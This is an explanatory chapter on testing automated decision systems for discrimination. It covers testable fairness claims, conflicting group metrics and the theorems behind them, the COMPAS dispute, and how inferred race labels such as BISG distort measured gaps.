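# Testing AI systems for fairness and non-discrimination, in the laboratory and in the field

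## What a fairness test has to show

Fairness testing means checking, with data or experiments, whether software that helps make decisions about people leaves some groups worse off than it should. Employers use such software to sort job applications, welfare offices to pick claims for investigation, police forces to match faces against a watchlist, and hospitals to choose patients for extra care. Buyers and regulators want to know whether these tools discriminate, but the people who know most about a tool are often its sellers.

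The California Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's civil rights regulations, gave two examples of discrimination that can happen without anyone intending it in *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). One is a hiring tool that rejects women because it copies the make-up of a mostly male workforce. The other is an advertising system that shows cashier jobs to women and taxi jobs to Black workers.

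### The basic terms

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or scores or ranks cases to inform those decisions. Despite the name, such systems rarely run without any human judgement, as *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, points out. Legal definitions also cover software that assists a human decision-maker. California's employment rules cover any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making", as worded in Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025). Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal departments must count tools that only give an officer a score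 or a summary, as well as résumé screeners that pick people for interview. A program that rejects applicants under 18, where the regulations set that age, does not count, because it does not replace any human judgement.

Many of these systems give each person a score, then flag, select or match people who score above a threshold that someone has set. Suppose a résumé screener scores 100 men and 100 women. With the threshold at 70, it sends 40 men and 36 women to interview; at 80, it sends 20 men and 10 women. An employer could change the threshold in a settings menu without changing the software, so a test result holds only for the threshold used in the test.

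A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine: sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. A group can be narrower than this list suggests. Acas, the British public body that advises on employment disputes, gives the example of people with an equivalent level of visual impairment, as opposed to disabled people as a whole. A tool could treat disabled applicants no worse than others on average and still shut out those with poor sight, which a tester who looked only at the average would miss.

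Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. In an example from Acas, a company that sells farm machinery rejects a woman's job application because it believes men have better technical skills and more credibility with customers. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Acas gives the example of an advert for a salesperson that requires ten years in retail. The rule is the same for everybody, but it excludes younger people who may well have the skills. American lawyers call the first kind disparate treatment and the second disparate impact.

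### Turning a slogan into a testable claim

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for home security systems and touch panels, and advertised it as having "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that the company had no adequate evidence for this claim. IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

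The slogan has no fixed meaning, so it is hard to say what evidence would have been adequate. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) backed the charge but declined to define "bias". He wrote that one reading requires equal error rates across sex and race. Other readings depend on whether the developers meant to discriminate, how hard they worked to avoid artificial disparities in training, or whether a disparity reflects something real that they could not remove at a sensible cost. He concluded that a seller who leaves the word undefined must be able to back up every reasonable reading of it. That rule is about advertising, but testers face the same difficulty, because if they choose a meaning for the vendor, they are testing their own claim instead of the vendor's.

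A claim becomes testable once its author has filled in six things. The figures on the right are invented.

| Part of the claim | IntelliVision's slogan | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Unstated | Release 4.2, at its factory threshold |
| Use | Unstated | Recognising residents at the front door |
| Population | Unstated | People who come to the door of US homes with the panel |
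| Measure | "Bias" | Share of residents the software fails to recognise; share of strangers it takes for residents |
| Tolerated difference | Zero | One percentage point for residents and a tenth of a point for strangers, between women and men and between any two of five listed racial groups |
| Period | Unstated | January to June 2026 |

The measure has two halves because one alone would be easy to satisfy. Software that opened the door to everyone would never fail a resident of any group. (The choice among measures is a large subject of its own, since some of them conflict.)

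A fairness claim should specify the system's version, its use and the population it affects, because a result for one combination is weak evidence about another. Canadian departments must treat an existing system as a new one if they change the population it affects or use it for a different service. They need not do so after routine maintenance, or after retraining that does not significantly affect how the system functions. The exemption for retraining seems weak for fairness, since a department can hardly know that the differences between groups have not changed unless it measures them again. A claim should also state the period it covers, because the people the system affects change even if the software stays the same.

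A fairness test needs a tolerance greater than zero, because two groups hardly ever produce identical error rates and no finite test could confirm that the underlying rates were identical. Somebody has to decide how much difference is too much, and they cannot derive the answer from statistics. A difference of one percentage point may be acceptable when the error leaves a door shut, but unacceptable when it sends the police to the wrong person.

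All six parts should be settled before testing starts. Otherwise a developer can try several measures and populations and publish whichever result looks best. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, warn of "d-hacking", short for discrimination hacking, a term they take from earlier work by Emily Black and others. A developer acting in good faith may still end up with a test that the system happens to pass, and then release a system that discriminates in use.

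### Evidence that someone else can check

A fairness claim is demonstrable if someone other than the developer can check the evidence for it. That person need not have run the test, but needs a record detailed enough to see what the testers did and find fault with it.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* against IntelliVision describes such a record fairly concretely. The company may not advertise a lack of bias unless it has "competent and reliable testing", meaning tests that qualified people carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods generally accepted by experts in the field. It must document the dates, methods and results of the tests; the source and number of the images; the number of different people shown; any alterations to the images; and any demographic or skin-tone information it collected.

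The separate count of people matters because fifty altered pictures of one woman are still evidence about only one woman. According to the FTC's complaint, IntelliVision advertised software trained on millions of faces when it had images of about 100,000 people and had generated variants of them. Padding test data in the same way would make a test seem to cover more people than it did.

The order also requires the company to record anything that contradicts or qualifies its results, and to keep contrary studies and complaints for five years after it last makes the claim. This may be the most useful provision, because without it a developer could run ten tests, keep only the three with good results, and appear to have strong evidence.

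The order has gaps as a general model because it binds only one company, does not stop that company's own staff from running the tests, and makes the records available to the FTC on request but not to customers. Buyers therefore have to ask vendors for evidence themselves. In *AI Fairness in Practice*, a workbook for British civil servants, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) tell anyone procuring an AI system to make sure the vendor can demonstrate how it has mitigated bias in both the system's development and its outputs. Buyers also have records to keep. In California, employers must keep automated-decision data for at least four years, and outsiders cannot recalculate the results without data of that kind.

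### "None found" and "ruled out"

Two vendors can both report that they tested for discrimination and found none, and mean very different things.

Suppose the first vendor tries a hiring tool on 20 men and 20 women with comparable qualifications, and the tool selects 10 of the men and 8 of the women. Chance could easily produce this gap of ten percentage points in so small a sample, so a standard significance test would not flag it, and the vendor can truthfully report that it found no discrimination. But the vendor has learned almost nothing, because with the usual 95 per cent margin of error, the data are compatible with anything from a gap of about 41 points in favour of men to one of about 21 points in favour of women.

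The second vendor uses 2,000 men and 2,000 women, and the tool selects 1,000 and 980. The margin now runs from about 4 points in favour of men to about 2 in favour of women. This vendor can make the much stronger statement that the test ruled out a gap of more than five points, at that level of confidence. The equivalence test is designed for such statements, and it requires the tester to show that a difference is smaller than a stated amount.

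Even the stronger statement covers only the measure the vendor chose. *Testing discrimination in practice* holds that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and that nobody should treat a pass as a certificate. It argues that a failure is more informative, because a study that finds discrimination proves that it exists and puts a lower bound on how common it is.

### From stored data to monitoring in use

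Testers generally start with what is cheap and harmless and move towards what is realistic and risky.

Developers usually start by running the system on stored data from old cases, such as last year's job applications, and comparing the results by group. They can use thousands of cases and repeat the test at will, and mistakes don't harm any applicants. But the applicants may come from another employer or another year, and the records often don't show how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

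Invented cases give the tester more control. Two CVs can be identical except for the name, so that any difference in score must come from the name or from random variation in the software. The tester can also write cases for groups that hardly appear in the stored data. But invented cases are less realistic, particularly in tests of language models. Zollo and colleagues note that developers tend to test these models with single questions at fixed settings, whereas users hold long conversations and change the settings.

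Tests on stored and invented cases are laboratory tests and do not affect real decisions. A shadow run does not affect them either, but it tests the system on real applications as they arrive, with the current mix of applicants and their typos and half-empty forms. Staff go on deciding as before without seeing the system's output, so a shadow run cannot show how they would use its scores.

The organisation needs a live pilot for that, meaning a limited period in which the output affects real cases. Leslie and colleagues distinguish a system's output, which is its immediate result, from the outcome, which is what happens once somebody has followed or ignored that result. For example, a screener might give men and women equal scores, while a recruiter overrules low scores more readily when the applicant is a man. The outcomes would then be unequal despite the equal outputs, and only a test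 that included the recruiter could reveal this. Because the pilot affects real people, any unfairness it uncovers has already hurt someone. The Government of Canada draws its regulatory line between experimentation, which means running a system on sample data in a test environment, and production, which includes even a small pilot if its outputs contribute to decisions about some clients.

Monitoring a system in use covers a longer period and more cases than earlier tests. It can therefore pick up the effects of later changes, such as recruiters getting used to the tool and no longer reading the CVs, the vendor shipping an update, or a factory closure changing who applies. Public bodies in Great Britain are legally required to consider the likely effect of an AI system on people with protected characteristics before they adopt it, and to monitor the actual effect during and after its introduction.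 If the system has unforeseen harmful effects on these people, public bodies may have to change how they use it or stop using it.

The earlier stages are still needed alongside the later ones. Real applicants never differ only in their names, so a live pilot lacks the control that the invented CVs provided.

The phrase "field experiment" can be confusing here because it comes from older research on discrimination by people. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered the method in the 1970s to study how sellers and landlords treated minority home buyers and renters. A field experiment tests the real decision-maker, usually without that person's knowledge, rather than a laboratory simulation, but the applicants can be fictional. Submitting invented CVs through an employer's live application portal is therefore a field experiment, while running the same CVs through a copy of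 the employer's software is a laboratory test.

### Disparity and discrimination

Most of these tests measure a disparity, which is a difference between groups in how they are treated by the system or the people using it. Unlawful discrimination requires more than a disparity.

Direct discrimination under the *Equality Act 2010* requires that the worse treatment be "because of" the protected characteristic. Selection rates alone do not establish this. An employer may select fewer women because fewer of the women who applied had the required licence. Another employer may hire men and women at identical rates and still have rejected one woman because she was a woman. Once a claimant has shown the cause, the employer generally cannot justify the treatment, though the Act allows that defence for age.

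Indirect discrimination also depends on justification. If a rule puts both a protected group and the person complaining at a particular disadvantage, the employer must show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Acas gives the example of a manufacturer that trades heavily with suppliers in India and, when it has to make redundancies, decides to keep at least one Hindi speaker. This may disadvantage staff who are not of Indian heritage, but it could be lawful because the employer considered teaching Hindi to others and concluded that it would take too long. Saving money alone is unlikely to justify a rule. US law is similar. Zollo and colleagues explain that an employer can defend a disparity by citing its business objectives, but must drop the tool if a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same objectives.

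Comparing outcomes between groups can show that one group is at a disadvantage, but not whether that disadvantage amounts to discrimination. Further tests can answer part of that question. An employer can check whether the score predicts job performance, and whether another threshold or tool would work as well with a smaller gap between groups.

Software also makes it harder to tell direct discrimination from indirect. A screener that has learned from past hiring may never see an applicant's sex but still pick up on features that go along with being male. Leslie and colleagues use such a tool to illustrate adverse treatment on the basis of protected characteristics, which is direct discrimination. Zollo and colleagues would use disparate impact, the indirect kind, to assess a screener that favours men without explicitly screening for gender. The gap in selection rates is the same under either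 label, but the label matters to the employer, who can try to justify indirect discrimination and mostly cannot justify direct discrimination.

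## Group metrics and why they conflict

To measure a disparity, a tester has to decide what to count. Several choices are sensible, and the same results can look fair on one measure and badly unfair on another.

### One set of cases, several measures

Suppose a welfare office uses software to pick benefit claims for investigation. To test the software, the office runs it on 200 old claims, and staff check every claim, flagged or not, to find out which were overpaid. Half the claimants are under 35 and half are older. Statisticians call a count like the following a confusion matrix.

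| | Under 35 | 35 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid and flagged (true positives) | 30 | 18 |
| Overpaid but not flagged (false negatives) | 20 | 12 |
| Correctly paid but flagged (false positives) | 20 | 12 |
| Correctly paid and not flagged (true negatives) | 30 | 58 |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the property the software predicts. Here it is 50 per cent for the younger claimants and 30 per cent for the older ones. The other common measures come from the same eight numbers.

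| Measure | Calculation | Under 35 | 35 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged ÷ whole group | 50% | 30% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all correctly paid | 40% | 17% |
| False negative rate | Missed ÷ all overpaid | 40% | 40% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 40% | 40% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ whole group | 20% | 12% |

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the reference group, usually the group with the highest rate. Here it is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. In hiring, where people want to be selected, a low ratio indicates a disadvantage for the group with the lower rate, which is how the ratio is interpreted under the American four-fifths rule of thumb. An investigation is a burden, so in this example the disadvantaged group is the younger one, which has the higher rate.

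Three of the measures count the same wrongly flagged people, 20 younger and 12 older, and differ only in what they divide by. A vendor could truthfully report a gap of zero, 8 or 23 percentage points.

Each measure corresponds to a different person's complaint. The selection rate matters to younger claimants as a group, because investigators select half of them and fewer than a third of older claimants, but it ignores whether the claims were correct. The false positive rate matters to a younger claimant whose claim was correct, and who had a 40 per cent risk of investigation compared with 17 per cent for an older person in the same position. The false discovery rate matters to people already under investigation, who want to know whether a flag is weaker evidence against them than against others. The false positive share, which Amsterdam chose for its welfare model, measures the burden on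 a whole community: one in five younger claimants is investigated despite a correct claim, compared with about one in eight older claimants.

The false negative rate matters a great deal when a flag brings help. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school that uses software to choose pupils for extra tutoring, where a false negative is a struggling pupil who gets no tutoring. The rate may seem of little interest when a flag leads to an investigation, because people don't complain about being overlooked.

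A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score turn out to have the predicted property equally often in each group. Poor calibration is a problem for whoever has to read the score. If a 7 meant a 60 per cent chance of overpayment for one group and 40 per cent for the other, an investigator would have good reason to treat two people with a 7 from different groups differently. A flag is a crude score with two values, and the one in the example isn't calibrated. Flagged claims were overpaid 60 per cent of the time in both groups, but 40 per cent of the younger group's unflagged claims were overpaid, compared with only 17 per cent of the older group's.

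A calibrated score can still produce unequal false discovery rates once someone sets a threshold, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. If the younger claimants above the threshold mostly score 9 and the older ones mostly score 7, flags on the younger group will be right more often, even though each score corresponds to the same probability in both groups.

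### Why the measures pull apart

In the example, the false positive rates differ even though the false negative and false discovery rates are equal. Simple arithmetic explains why. For a group of N people, let p be the base rate, FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flags that are correct, which is one minus the false discovery rate.

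1. The number with the property is pN, and the software flags (1−FNR) × pN of them.
2. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR) × pN.
3. The number of people without the property is (1−p)N. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the false positive rate.

N cancels, which leaves the identity that Chouldechova uses:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

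With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, the last two factors multiply to 0.4 in both groups. The first factor is 0.5/0.5, or 1, for the younger claimants and 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, for the older ones. The false positive rate must therefore be 40 per cent for the younger group and about 17 per cent for the older one. The younger group has more overpaid claims to catch, so it gets more flags, including more wrong ones. It also has fewer correctly paid claimants, so the wrongly flagged make up a larger share of them.

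The office could lower the younger group's false positive rate to 17 per cent, but that group's PPV or false negative rate would then have to change. If the office kept the PPV at 0.6, it would miss about 74 per cent of the younger group's overpaid claims. If it kept the false negative rate at 40 per cent, about 78 per cent of flags would be correct for younger claimants, compared with 60 per cent for older ones.

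### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a product that gives criminal defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later court and jail records. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the journalists treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. (Arrests are an imperfect record of offending, and possibly more so for one group than another.)

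| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have had a higher-risk score, while white reoffenders were more likely than Black reoffenders to have had a low one. Northpointe, which sells the software, "unequivocally rejects" this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. Its main measure was predictive parity, meaning equal positive predictive value (PPV) across groups, and the groups' PPVs differ by only four percentage points.

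Northpointe also objected that the threshold was too low and that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reported that raising the threshold to count only "high" scores made the disparity worse, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely to get a high score as white defendants who did not reoffend.

ProPublica's answer on base rates was weaker. It cited the likelihood ratio, which is the share of reoffenders with a higher score divided by the share of non-reoffenders with one. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend. But in its own data, 59 per cent of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, against 63 per cent of Black defendants. When two groups have the same PPV,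 the one with the higher base rate must have the lower likelihood ratio, so comparing these ratios repeated the original disagreement in another form.

Chouldechova's identity explains most of what the two sides were arguing about. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been about 27 per cent, still far below the 45 per cent for Black defendants. Northpointe could not have removed the gap in error rates while keeping its own measure equal. The gap can still do harm. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone rated high-risk the longest penalty and everyone else the shortest. If those penalties were 100 days apart, the Broward error rates would give Black defendants who did not reoffend penalties averaging 21 days longer than those of white defendants who did not reoffend.

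Both sides also worked from faulty data, because Northpointe analysed ProPublica's dataset without noticing an error in it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had dropped recently assessed people who had not reoffended but kept 998 who had. Removing those 998 people lowers the base rates to 43 and 30 per cent and the PPVs to 55 and 49 per cent. The false positive rates don't change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. The error therefore inflated the PPVs, which Northpointe relied on, but did not affect ProPublica's headline finding.

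### What the impossibility theorems prove

Chouldechova's theorem follows from the identity. If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, they can't also have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The theorem assumes a yes-or-no flag, a yes-or-no outcome and at least some wrong flags. If software never flagged anyone wrongly, its false positive rate would be zero in both groups, and it could miss 40 per cent of cases in each and still be equal on all three measures.

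Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that represent probabilities. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70 per cent have the property.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
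- Balance for the negative class: people who lack it also get the same average score in both groups.

No scoring method can meet all three unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

The welfare example shows why. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate, so the averages are 0.5 and 0.3. If the scores are also balanced, this difference can come only from the younger group's 20 additional overpaid claims per hundred. For those 20 claims to raise the average by 0.2, overpaid claims must score a full point higher on average than correctly paid ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is possible only if the software gives every overpaid claim a 1 and every correctly paid claim a 0.

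Better software engineering cannot remove the conflict, because the theorem that Kleinberg and colleagues proved holds even when the designer knows the true probability of the outcome for every combination of recorded facts. The theorem also applies to human judges. They also proved an approximate version, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

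Requiring equal selection rates as well creates further conflicts. Smola and Smola (2026) show in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when base rates differ between two groups, a score with the same distribution in both cannot be calibrated, and it can have equal error rates only if it gives no information about the outcome. They trace the debate to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers studying educational and employment tests found similar conflicts.

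### What the theorems leave open

A system can improve on one measure without getting worse on another, although people often take these results to rule that out. Suppose an earlier release of the welfare software had wrongly flagged 30 younger claimants instead of 20, with everything else unchanged. Its PPV for that group would have been 50 per cent, ten points below the older group's, and its false positive rate 60 per cent, 43 points above. The current release would then have closed the PPV gap, cut the false positive gap to 23 points and left the false negative rates unchanged. Most real systems probably have some room for improvements like this.

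The theorems also do not rule out near-equality on every measure. Bell and colleagues allowed differences of up to five points in the false positive rate, the false negative rate and PPV. They found that, in theory, many combinations of these rates satisfy all three limits when base rates differ by less than 20 points. They then searched five real datasets for groups of people that a system could select within those limits. For employment in New York, with base rates of 44 per cent for women and 49 per cent for men, they found such a selection at every size they tried. For results in a Ukrainian school exam in German, with base rates of 27 per cent in the countryside and 9 per cent in towns, they found none. They used the known outcomes to make these selections, so the work shows that fair selections exist but does not show that anyone can train software to find them.

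The tolerance is also easier for accurate systems to meet because it is measured in percentage points. If the welfare software's PPV rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in both groups, with the same false negative rate, the false positive rates would fall to 6.7 and 2.9 per cent. The gap would be under four points, so the system would pass. But the younger group's rate would still be 2.3 times the older group's, because the identity fixes that ratio whenever PPV and the false negative rate are equal across groups. Whether this counts as near-equality depends on whether one cares about differences or ratios.

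Other researchers have found ways round the theorems by changing the problem. One approach is to require calibration of the score and equal error rates from a separate decision rule that uses it. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar on when this is possible. The same paper drops the assumption that people's behaviour is fixed. If claimants report their income more carefully because they know how the office picks cases, the base rates depend on the rule, and the paper constructs cases in which both error rates and PPV are equal across groups. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a counterexample in which predictions of amounts, such as how much the office overpaid, are calibrated and balanced without being perfect. These results show that exceptions exist, but a tester with a yes-or-no flag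 and last year's claims will usually still face the conflict.

### Objections to group metrics

Group averages can hide disparities that affect smaller groups, as in the earlier example of applicants with poor sight. This can also happen where two characteristics combine. In a test with 100 correctly paid claimants in each of four groups, the software might wrongly flag 60 young women, 20 young men, 20 older women and 60 older men. The false positive rate would be 40 per cent for women, men, the young and the old, so a tester who checked sex and age separately would find no disparity.

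COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. In Broward County, women with a score of 7 reoffended about 55 per cent of the time and men with the same score about 65 per cent, according to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023).

Testers should check the combined groups as well, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. Base rates differ at least as much between the combined groups as between the broad ones, so, as Bell and colleagues point out, equality on several measures tends to become harder to reach. Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness. If the data for two groups differ at all, a system can pass every test on the list and fail some other comparison. Their proof counts any statistical difference between the groups as a potential violation, including many that nobody would call unfair, but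 it still supports the earlier warning against treating a pass as a certificate.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) raise a more damaging objection in an earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They argue that error rates reflect how each group's risks are spread around the threshold, and can differ even when everyone faces the same standard. The later version uses the example of diabetes screening. About 11 per cent of Asian Americans and 9 per cent of White Americans have diabetes, and one proposal is to screen anyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5 per cent. Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculate that this would mean screening 79 per cent of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67 per cent of White Americans without it, because more Asian Americans have risks just above the threshold. Screening equal shares of the two groups would require a threshold of about 2.2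 per cent for Asian Americans and 1 per cent for White Americans, so some Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test and some White patients would have an unnecessary one.

The false positive rate can improve while a group's situation gets worse. In another of Corbett-Davies and Goel's examples, prosecutors start pursuing minor drug offences that mostly involve Black people. Courts release the people arrested before trial because they are low-risk. The extra arrests therefore increase the number of Black defendants who don't reoffend but not the number wrongly detained, which lowers the false positive rate for Black defendants.

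These examples show that a gap in error rates is poor evidence of a double standard, but it is still good evidence of who bears the mistakes, which is what ProPublica's readers cared about. The same-threshold defence also depends on accurate risk estimates, which a tester can't assume. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) finds that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so a system that picks the highest scorers tends to leave them out, even though it applies the same threshold to everyone. A tester who finds a gap should therefore check whether the scores separate cases equally well within each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel did this with a model they built on the Broward data and found that it ranked Black and white defendants about equally well.

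Error rates can also be equalised by levelling down, which means making one group worse off without helping the other. The welfare office could equalise its false positive rates by flagging 16 more correctly paid older claimants, which would raise the older group's rate to 40 per cent, the same as for claimants under 35. Nobody under 35 would be better off. Corbett-Davies and Goel show a subtler version, in which they made their model's scores for Black defendants less accurate. The false positive rates became equal once the probability of those scores ranking a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender had fallen from 76 to 57 per cent, barely better than chance. A court using those scores would then select Black defendants for detention largely by chance, instead of detaining the riskiest.

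A test that reported only the gap would record both changes as progress. A test can avoid this by reporting each group's actual rates alongside the gap and comparing them with the rates before the change. Levelling down is also avoidable in at least some cases. Bell and colleagues cite Rodolfa and others, who equalised false negative rates in four public-policy problems with negligible loss of PPV.

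### Choosing a measure

No theorem determines which measure to prefer, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one. The choice is a value judgment that depends on how being flagged affects people and whose complaint deserves priority.

The case for equal false positive rates is strongest when a mistake deprives someone of their freedom or income. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this argument about detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. It suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and calibration for a clinical score read by a doctor.

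Calibration is useful whenever a human reads the score, because a score that means different things for different groups encourages the reader to treat those groups differently. By itself, though, it offers little protection against discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants and so bases its risk scores on postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants within each postcode default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas.

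A tester can check for equal selection rates without knowing who was qualified, which helps when the records are bad. Chouldechova thinks the metric is well suited to hiring and university admissions, where the law or a policy may favour proportional shares, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Its weakness is that an employer could satisfy it by choosing carefully among men and at random among women.

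The false positive share suits a public body that worries about the total burden it puts on a community. But it can understate the risk to individuals when a group's base rate is high. In the welfare example, the share was 20 per cent for younger claimants, but a younger claimant with a correct claim faced a 40 per cent risk of a false positive.

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everybody. A single standard is appealing, and it gives the best result for each person if errors harm everyone equally. They accept that it may not suit cases where errors harm some people more than others, where resources are limited, or where one decision affects other people. In the later version of their paper, they ask designers to argue about consequences directly, such as how many people would get a needless test and how many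 would go untreated. That seems right but incomplete, because somebody still has to decide how many needless tests one missed case is worth, and the people being tested may disagree with those making the calculation.

Which metric the welfare office should prioritize depends largely on what it does after flagging a claimant. If an investigator sends a letter asking for a payslip, the office could reasonably settle for equal false discovery rates, which it already has. If the office stops payments until the investigation ends, younger claimants who did nothing wrong are more than twice as likely as older ones to be left without money for rent, and the difference in false positive rates is much harder to ignore.

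## Group labels, sample size and uncertainty

The welfare office in the earlier example knew every claimant's age, but testers often have no record of ethnicity, religion or disability, and sometimes not even of gender, as in a Barcelona audit discussed later. They cannot calculate any of the group metrics without these labels, and even with them they learn very little if the sample includes too few people.

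### Where group labels come from

The obvious way to find out someone's group is to ask. *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) explains that US federal guidelines prefer self-report for race. But people can decline to answer, and whether they answer is correlated with their economic circumstances, so people with group labels may differ from those without them.

Group labels in official records often look self-reported but are somebody else's impression. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez cite evidence that mortgage lenders are more likely to contradict an applicant's own answer about race when the lender and applicant belong to different racial groups. They also cite evidence that some highway patrol officers may have misreported drivers' race to conceal bias. Testers should be especially wary of labels supplied by the people whose decisions they are testing.

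Labels can also come from photographs. These labels record how a person looks to an observer, so they are arguably the right ones when the concern is that a recruiter will react to appearance. They are less suited to testing how software treats people who identify with a group, and two observers may label the same face differently.

The last option is to infer the label from other data. American lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces fair-lending law, has had to check car loans without knowing any borrower's race. Its solution, described in the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), was Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). BISG combines census data on how people with each surname describe their race with census data on where each racial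 group lives:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ (the same product added up over all races)

Suppose an applicant is called Smith. On the census surname list, 73 per cent of Smiths are non-Hispanic white. To simplify the calculation, assume that the other 27 per cent are all Black, although some belong to other groups. Suppose also that the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 100,000 of the country's white adults and 8 in every 100,000 of its Black adults.

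1. For white, the product is 0.73 × 1 = 0.73.
2. For Black, it is 0.27 × 8 = 2.16.
3. The probability that the applicant is Black is 2.16 ÷ (0.73 + 2.16), or about 75 per cent.

The surname alone suggested a white applicant, and the address reversed that.

The multiplication is valid only if surname and address are unrelated within each racial group. They are often related, because relatives with the same surname tend to live near each other, and a broad label such as "Asian" covers several nationalities with their own surnames and neighbourhoods. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) relaxes the assumption by adding voter-file data on how surnames are spread across places.

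The CFPB tested BISG on about 217,000 mortgage applications that recorded race. It dropped 12 per cent of them, nearly all because the surname was not on the census list. Among the rest, BISG gave a randomly chosen Black applicant a higher probability of being Black than a randomly chosen applicant of another race 95 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for American Indian applicants was only 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

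Some analysts turn these probabilities into labels, counting a person as Hispanic, for example, only if the probability is at least 80 per cent. In the CFPB's data, this rule labelled 8,314 applicants as Hispanic, although 11,073 had described themselves that way, and about 13 per cent of those it labelled were not Hispanic. The CFPB uses the probabilities directly instead.

### How inferred labels distort a gap

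Wrong labels mix the groups together, which tends to make a gap between them look smaller. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters with labels from a version of BISG that also uses first names. About 74 per cent of the people this method labelled Black had described themselves as Black. It labelled nearly a third of self-described Black voters as white.

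Suppose a hiring tool selected 40 per cent of white applicants and 20 per cent of Black applicants, and a tester labelled the applicants' race with the same errors. Leaving other groups aside, about 23 per cent of the group labelled Black would be white, and 11 per cent of the group labelled white would be Black. The tester would measure selection rates of about 38 per cent for the group labelled white and 25 per cent for the group labelled Black, a gap of 13 points instead of the true 20.

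That calculation assumes that the labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome. In practice they often are related, and the measured gap can then grow instead of shrinking. Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average car insurance quote for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters when grouped by self-reported race. Errors unrelated to the premiums would have cut this gap to $1.71, but the inferred labels gave $3.42. The method is more likely to label someone Black in a heavily Black area, and premiums also depend on the area, so the errors are correlated with the premiums. This dataset probably exaggerates the effect, because only place, age and sex could make premiums differ between voters.

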